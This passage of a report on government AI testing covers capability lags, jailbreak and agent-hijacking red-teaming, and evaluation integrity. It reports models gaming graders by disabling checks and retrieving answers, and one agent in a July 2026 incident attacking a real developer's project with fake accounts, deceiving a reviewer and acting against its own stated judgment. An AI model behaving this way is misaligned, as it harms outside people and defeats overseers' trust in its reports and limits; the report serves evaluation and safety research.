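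This is broader evidence than a comparison of PortBench with SWE-bench Verified, but it has a similar problem. All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning tests were private, so some of the difference may be due to the subject rather than the secrecy. Some of the private tests may also have leaked to American companies. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, and testers send ARC-AGI-2 tasks to the developers of closed models every time they test one. If those companies trained on the questions, their models would have passed the marks too early, and the lag would look longer than it is.

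The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, according to the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four domains | About 6 overall, 4 for hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 against closed models, hacking only | 4–7 |
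| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the models it found similar. China may have gained two months on the United States between April and June, as the figures suggest, but CAISI's tests had also changed. The July assessment had no abstract reasoning test such as ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks on which V4 had done worst.

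In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single number because doing so hides which abilities the open models have caught up on. The table supports this. For someone who defends computer networks, the relevant figure is probably the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking, which suggests how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's abilities. UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

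A newer Chinese model has since matched a more recent American one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Claude Mythos 5. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good, because three successes are consistent with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Two new OpenAI models had also completed a harder simulated attack that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete. UK AISI still estimated the usual lag at about four to seven months.

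### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI have worked together on several models. Their most detailed joint publication on a Chinese model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they released on July 23, one week after Moonshot announced the model.

In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The two institutes tested only hacking, and found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. In a 32-step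 attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5.

ExploitBench is public, so secrecy doesn't explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on it than in Moonshot's announcement. The Decoder suggests the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would be trained on few examples of hacking. It could then do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench without having memorised anything.

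How far behind Kimi K3 appears also depends on which American models it is compared with, and the institutes did not name the ones in their average. Kimi K3 would have looked close behind if it had been compared with Opus 4.8 alone. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, only about 6 points more than Kimi K3 scored in the joint test.

The joint test provides little evidence of how well the two institutes agree, because they published a single set of results. Their separate work on GLM-5.2 is more informative. It is reassuring that both found it about as capable as Opus 4.6, even though they used different hacking tasks and budgets.

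The same model can get different scores from different tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment, with a standard error of 0.9, but 24% in the joint test. Neither publication explains the difference. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the ARC Prize Foundation gave Opus 4.6 about 69% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.5 85%, while CAISI gave them 63% and 79%. CAISI averages the scores differently, which may explain why both of its scores are about 6 points lower. Both testers still found the two models about 16 points apart. It is therefore safer to compare models using scores from one tester than scores from different testers.

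### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for mistakes. In May CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description, but its July assessment still covered the test in two sentences. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many programs it contains, how hard they are, or whether the instructions leave out details that the hidden tests require.

Mythos Preview passed 80.1% of the test cases, so at most about a fifth of them can be impossible to pass. GLM-5.2 failed 58%, so broken test cases can't explain most of its failures. Vague instructions might still favour a model that happens to do what CAISI wanted.

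A secret test may also be less secret for some models than for others. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own cloud servers, so their developers never received the questions. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services that it did not control. There is no evidence that either company has used PortBench questions for training, but each new test of a closed model is another chance for the questions to leak.

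Another objection is that the lag comes from a few benchmarks. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace V4's low overall score to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The weighting supports this. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Among the nine benchmarks that V4 took, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only hacking test, ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, and PortBench is one of two software engineering tests, so these three carry half the total weight. CAISI also ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles and estimated the rest of that score with item response theory.

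Brand and Lambert compare CAISI's result with Epoch AI's index, which also uses item response theory but covers other benchmarks. That index shows a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek R1, so the choice of tests changes the estimate by at least a month, and perhaps by several. Because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, it couldn't choose them after seeing the results, but that doesn't show it chose the right ones. Weighting the benchmarks equally is simple and hard to manipulate, but few users need abstract puzzles as much as they need programming.

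The critics also disagree with each other about the true gap between open and closed models. Brand thinks it is smaller than Lambert does. The WeirdML team, which does not work for a government, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, in line with CAISI's figure of 8 months.

### How settings change the scores

A tester who sets up a model badly will underestimate it, and if the test is secret, nobody will know. CAISI guards against this mainly by first repeating some of the developer's own tests. It reproduced Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, and DeepSeek's published result for V4 on GPQA Diamond. It also used the developers' recommended settings. CAISI is therefore unlikely to have installed either model wrongly or run a damaged copy.

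But GPQA Diamond and the AIME consist of short questions, so reproducing those scores does not test the scaffold that CAISI uses when a model has to write software or break into a program. CAISI says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and computing budget.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the difference between two leading models. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on problems from PUMaC, a mathematics contest. If that score fell by 5 to 10 points, GLM-5.2's odds of success would fall by a factor of about 2 to 4, which is more than GPT-5.5's lead on SWE-bench Verified, a factor of 1.4.

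Brand and Lambert argue that CAISI and Epoch AI both test programming with setups that are too simple. The model can run commands in a loop until it uses up a fixed budget, whereas many developers train their models to work in richer tools such as Claude Code. They point out that Bun, a large software project, has moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, much more than a low score on PortBench would suggest. They want testers to use each model's preferred tools and prompts. Like any tailored scaffold, this would work better for finding one model's limits than for comparing models.

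It isn't clear which models a simple setup hurts most. UK AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its methods to them. It did check whether the computing budget affected its comparison. GLM-5.2 and V4 still matched the same closed models when UK AISI used a larger set of tasks and raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text). CAISI has published no similar check for PortBench, where each model had a budget of one million tokens, with most of the text it read counted at a reduced rate.

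Models can also cost very different amounts to run on the same number of tokens. UK AISI estimated that a full run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. For $85, someone could run V4 about 70 times, and one of those runs might succeed at a task V4 usually fails. A comparison at equal cost would therefore probably show a smaller gap.

### The government's interest in the result

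CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". The results also feed into policy arguments. After DeepSeek released V4, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the American lead at about seven months, credited it partly to limits on China's access to computing power, and called for tighter limits.

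Officials would prefer a large gap if they want credit for American success, but a small one if they want money for an American alternative. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) helped produce a report that treats Chinese open-weight models as a strategic threat, partly because they perform nearly as well as the best American ones.

The best protection against either is a result that other people can reproduce. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests, including the hacking tests on which the model clearly trailed GPT-5.5. Nobody outside CAISI can do the same with PortBench, but CAISI could let another institute run it independently, or publish the questions once it has replaced them.

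## What do testers find when they attack a model's safeguards?

The better a model is at hacking or biology, the more it could help a criminal who got past its safeguards. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 therefore covered the model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards.

Testers mainly try two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so the user gets help the model should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful requests. In agent hijacking, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, file or web page, and the agent follows them while working for the user.

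### Why a fixed list understates the risk

The simplest test of safeguards is to send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. This doesn't show whether a criminal who is refused could succeed by trying something else. Developers can also train a model to resist known attacks, and it will then refuse more of the requests on an old list even if new attacks work as well as ever.

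OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra. OpenAI expected this because the prompts were designed to beat those models, so the comparison favours Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing, but the attackers could not adapt their prompts to Astra's answers.

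OpenAI also used attackers that read each reply and changed their approach. A model passed this test only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably succeed more often than this calculation implies.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts based on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for the requests failed almost every time, and most of the successes again came from attacks that adapted to the model.

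### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | How testers get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests answered | Send harmful requests and count how many the model complies with | Whether another wording would work, and whether the answers are any use |
| Detail in the answer | Look for the specific points that a useful answer would contain | Whether the details are correct |
| Attack success rate | Divide successful attacks by attempts | How skilled the attackers were, and how much harm each success could do |
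| Expert time | Record how long skilled testers need to find a jailbreak | How quickly other people could copy it |
| Attacker's cost | Estimate the cost of breaking the safeguards reliably | How much harm the attacker could then do |

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. This matters a lot in computer security, where most people who ask for help are defenders.

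None of the five measures reflects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In Anthropic's example, a user jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. An attack success rate would count it as one success in either case.

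### GLM-5.2's uneven refusals

CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a secret set of 30 single requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its replies less detailed. By the first two measures in the table, the model looked fairly well protected.

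CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome. Each task allowed up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and the model never refused.

The likely reason is that these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Security professionals also build such attacks, to test their own systems. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how openly a request states a criminal aim than on how the work could be used. A refusal score based on the 30 requests would therefore have been badly misleading about the help a capable hacker is most likely to want.

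Ten tasks is a small sample, and all of them involved one piece of software. With no refusals in ten, the true refusal rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task, and GLM-5.2 scored well below the best American models on ExploitBench. Still, Oathout and colleagues seem right to advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

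GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of how readily the model answers than of how dangerous its answers are.

### Filters off for ability, on for protection

For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, such as the filters around the model, so that blocked answers would not hide what the models could do. For the safeguard tests, CAISI tested American models with the filters on, as they are for the public.

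The models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them throughout testing, so some ability scores may be slightly too low. CAISI could work around refusals when it tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability before release, because OpenAI supplied both a launch version and one with reduced refusals. CAISI's experts used the second when the first refused.

CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, because people who run the model on their own computers get none. CAISI's safeguard results therefore compare products as people would receive them. They don't show whether Z.ai or the American companies are better at training a model to refuse. CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service, which might behave differently.

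### Why people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards

Someone who downloads a model escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. The model's trained refusals remain, but they depend on its parameters, which the user can now change. UK AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse this way, and that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, and changing its parameters can only make misuse easier.

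Open-weight models tend to be less well protected than closed ones, even when their parameters are unchanged. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI tested models with 1,849 prompts about hacking misuse. The leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of them, while every closed model stayed under 16% and the two best under 1%. Davies (2025), who leads a red team at UK AISI, estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

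In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work might have made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts, but it could not stop people from altering the parameters once they were released.

### Agent hijacking

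The US centre published its first hijacking experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, before it was renamed CAISI. It tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models in AgentDojo. In that public test, an agent does simulated office work, banking and similar jobs, and some of the data contain hidden instructions.

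The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and UK AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on other office tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed, so the whole increase came from the attackers' effort. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, although nobody had designed them for those.

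The centre also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. A rise to only 80% suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time while others hardly ever did. The average doesn't show this variation, or that the tasks ranged in seriousness from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

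Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but attacks have also worked on newer ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

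The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But they couldn't adapt their attack over several turns, and the overall rate includes beginners' failed attempts. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off.

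Lists of public attacks can also miss weaknesses in the more resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on these models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but not on any closed model. Publishing only those attacks was responsible, but a tester who used only them would have concluded that all the closed models were safe.

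CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by using two kinds of attack. For each malicious task and hiding place, it found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then tried that attack on another set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking is tentative.

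Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with the US centre still among its partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers have also reported large improvements. In OpenAI's automated tests, 0.21% of hijacking attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77%. But OpenAI used a similar automated attacker to train Astra, so the model may be less resistant to other attackers. At a 0.21% success rate, someone who could make 330 independent attempts would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

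### Flaws that developers fixed

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described flaws that the American and British testers had found. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

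CAISI at first thought these two flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, people who knew both conventional hacking and AI found that attackers could use them.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, improved how it enforced its policies and retrained some filters, but did not say how long these fixes took. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards much stronger. Searching for a universal jailbreak then set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning, so they could find flaws that most criminals would miss.

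Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways testers got past the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones open. Anthropic did not say how long the fixes took.

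NIST refers readers to the companies' accounts for details, as does AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The flaws were real, but companies have more reason to publicise the ones they fixed than any they couldn't, so we can't tell from these accounts what share of flaws get repaired.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the hacking safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model was unavailable for more than two weeks while the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, so the jailbreak gave attackers few new abilities. According to Anthropic,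 CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### How much expert time safeguards withstand

UK AISI often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested, but UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the time needed had differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

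Protection can also be uneven within a single model. Davies found that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have probably worked hardest to prevent the misuse they fear most. Scores on ability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

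*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This result and the earlier seven-hour one may cover different subjects, and the testers' tools had improved in between, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving. In February, UK AISI had introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, experts will need fewer hours to break the same safeguards.

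A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break would stop most casual users, but not a well-organised criminal group. Once someone shares a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes to get past the safeguard.

Estimating the cost of breaking a model's safeguards makes it easier to compare that cost with what an attacker might gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost to reliably get help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks from four models under identical conditions. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts.

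### When testers find nothing

FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol does not show that they are safe, because more attempts might succeed. In the hijacking competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 61% chance that 100 attempts would all fail. Participants made many more attempts than that and found a number of successful attacks. For all 13 models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

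A test that finds no way past the safeguards gives only a lower bound on the effort needed by attackers with similar skill, tools and access. "No universal jailbreak in 200 hours" is more useful than "no universal jailbreak found", which could describe a test that lasted one afternoon. The result is stronger if the testers could see the filters' scores and did not have to worry about bans, since a criminal would lack those advantages. It may no longer hold once someone invents a new technique.

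Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It now invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, hoping to fix the serious ones before criminals use them. Z.ai can't fix jailbreaks in the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

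## Do models behave the same when they are being tested?

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. An agent may cheat to get a high score, which makes it look more capable than it is. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which makes it look safer than it is. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less capable and therefore less dangerous than it is.

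### Cheating for a higher score

CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count a solution as cheating if the model exploited a gap between what the testers wanted to measure and the task they built, regardless of the model's intentions. CAISI's *Background* explains that a score gained through a loophole is misleading whether or not anyone told the model to avoid it. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower.

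Hamin and Edelman distinguish two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information during the test that gives away the answer. Cybench, for example, consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions in which contestants had to find a secret piece of text called a flag. Many contestants later posted their solutions online, and GPT-5 found a flag in one of these posts and submitted it.

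In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the task. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, a check inside a program failed under certain conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause, but it switched off the check and passed.

The table shows how often CAISI found that a model had succeeded by cheating. CVE-Bench tests whether models can attack software by using a particular known flaw.

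| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

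Average cheating rates over several models can be misleading. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified problems and found five cases of grader gaming, all by o4-mini, which raised its score by about one percentage point. In the same runs, o3 solved two problems by looking up later versions of the code, which added less than half a point to its score. CAISI found no successful cheating by the other three models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the fault was mostly in the tasks. CAISI's version includes some private tasks, but a model can still find faults in how those are scored.

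The low rates for SWE-bench Verified may also be out of date. In Jain's later study, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded by retrieving the existing fix in about 55% of its attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Jain and CAISI used different benchmarks and methods, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly, by making versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so any success had to come from cheating. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Models probably cheat less often on ordinary tasks, where they can also succeed honestly.

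### How AI reviewers searched the records

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, the commands it gave and the results. CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it used other AI models to review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each reviewer received:

- a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore;
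- the transcript;
- the original score and, where available, the intended solution.

The reviewer named any type of cheating it found, gave its confidence from 1 to 10, and listed the messages with the evidence. CAISI averaged the scores from several reviewers and reported cases that scored at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded. They did not read all the other transcripts, so some cheating may have gone undetected, and CAISI calls its rates lower bounds.

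The reviewers also found many attempted shortcuts that failed. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, so they did not affect the scores. A company about to give an agent access to its files might still want to know how often the agent tries a shortcut.

CAISI changed its tests as a result. Programming tests now run without internet access, and hacking tests allow it only for installing software and visiting approved sites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up more information about the flaw, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI rewrote the instructions to allow that download and to state that crashing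 the server without using the flaw counts as a failure.

### What transcripts add to a score

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. It did not name the models, which came out between February 2024 and May 2025.

One model, labelled B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It sent hundreds of refusals through the tool for submitting answers instead of ending the run. If B4 would have solved half of the attempts it refused and half of the rest, refusing 30% of them would have cut its success rate from 50% to 35%.

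The headline result was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Random refusals would barely affect this figure, because the model would usually succeed on another attempt, but B4's refusals seem to have clustered on certain tasks. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the two main tools for running commands. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks that the model had not attempted.

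Some older models started a task and then gave up, telling the user it was impossible or asking for help. UK AISI also found that two reasoning models from one developer had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". Different instructions might have raised these models' scores. A table of results would have counted a model that refused a task, one that gave up and one that was unable to do it all as failures.

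### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, and in each run an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had internet access, so they could download tools, and that the developers' filters against hacking were off. Both were common practice in tests of how much a model can do.

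In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target is likely to install. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried this after permitted methods failed. It concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there without properly checking whether it was connected to the test. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with UK AISI.

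Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused to approve the change. An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

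On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

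The agents had not escaped from a sealed environment, as OpenAI's models had before they broke into Hugging Face. UK AISI had given them the internet connection they misused. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to hear this. (Alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including within the limits they set.)

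Faulty instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, they barred the agent from the part of the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this fault. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, which fits the results on the impossible benchmarks. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

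Mythos 5 never retrieved the data in the run with the supply-chain attack. It would have scored zero for that run, the same as an agent that gave up after ten minutes.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access.

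A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold regularly replaces the history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another AI system generated realistic website responses. In separate trials, the team asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

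After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. It usually stopped only when the team also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The facts about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. An explicit order changed its actions most of the time. A tester who only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable would have been misled about how it would act. The order might have worked better in the original instructions, where testers normally put such limits.

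Six of the seven models in this comparison kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments of this kind than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and all of its invalid arguments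 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was human, so a bad argument for that conclusion would be harder to spot. The team also lacked details of Anthropic's training that could have shown where the habit came from.

In four other incidents, Anthropic's models had a better reason to think their targets were simulated. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, but found nothing else as serious.

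### Did newer models behave better?

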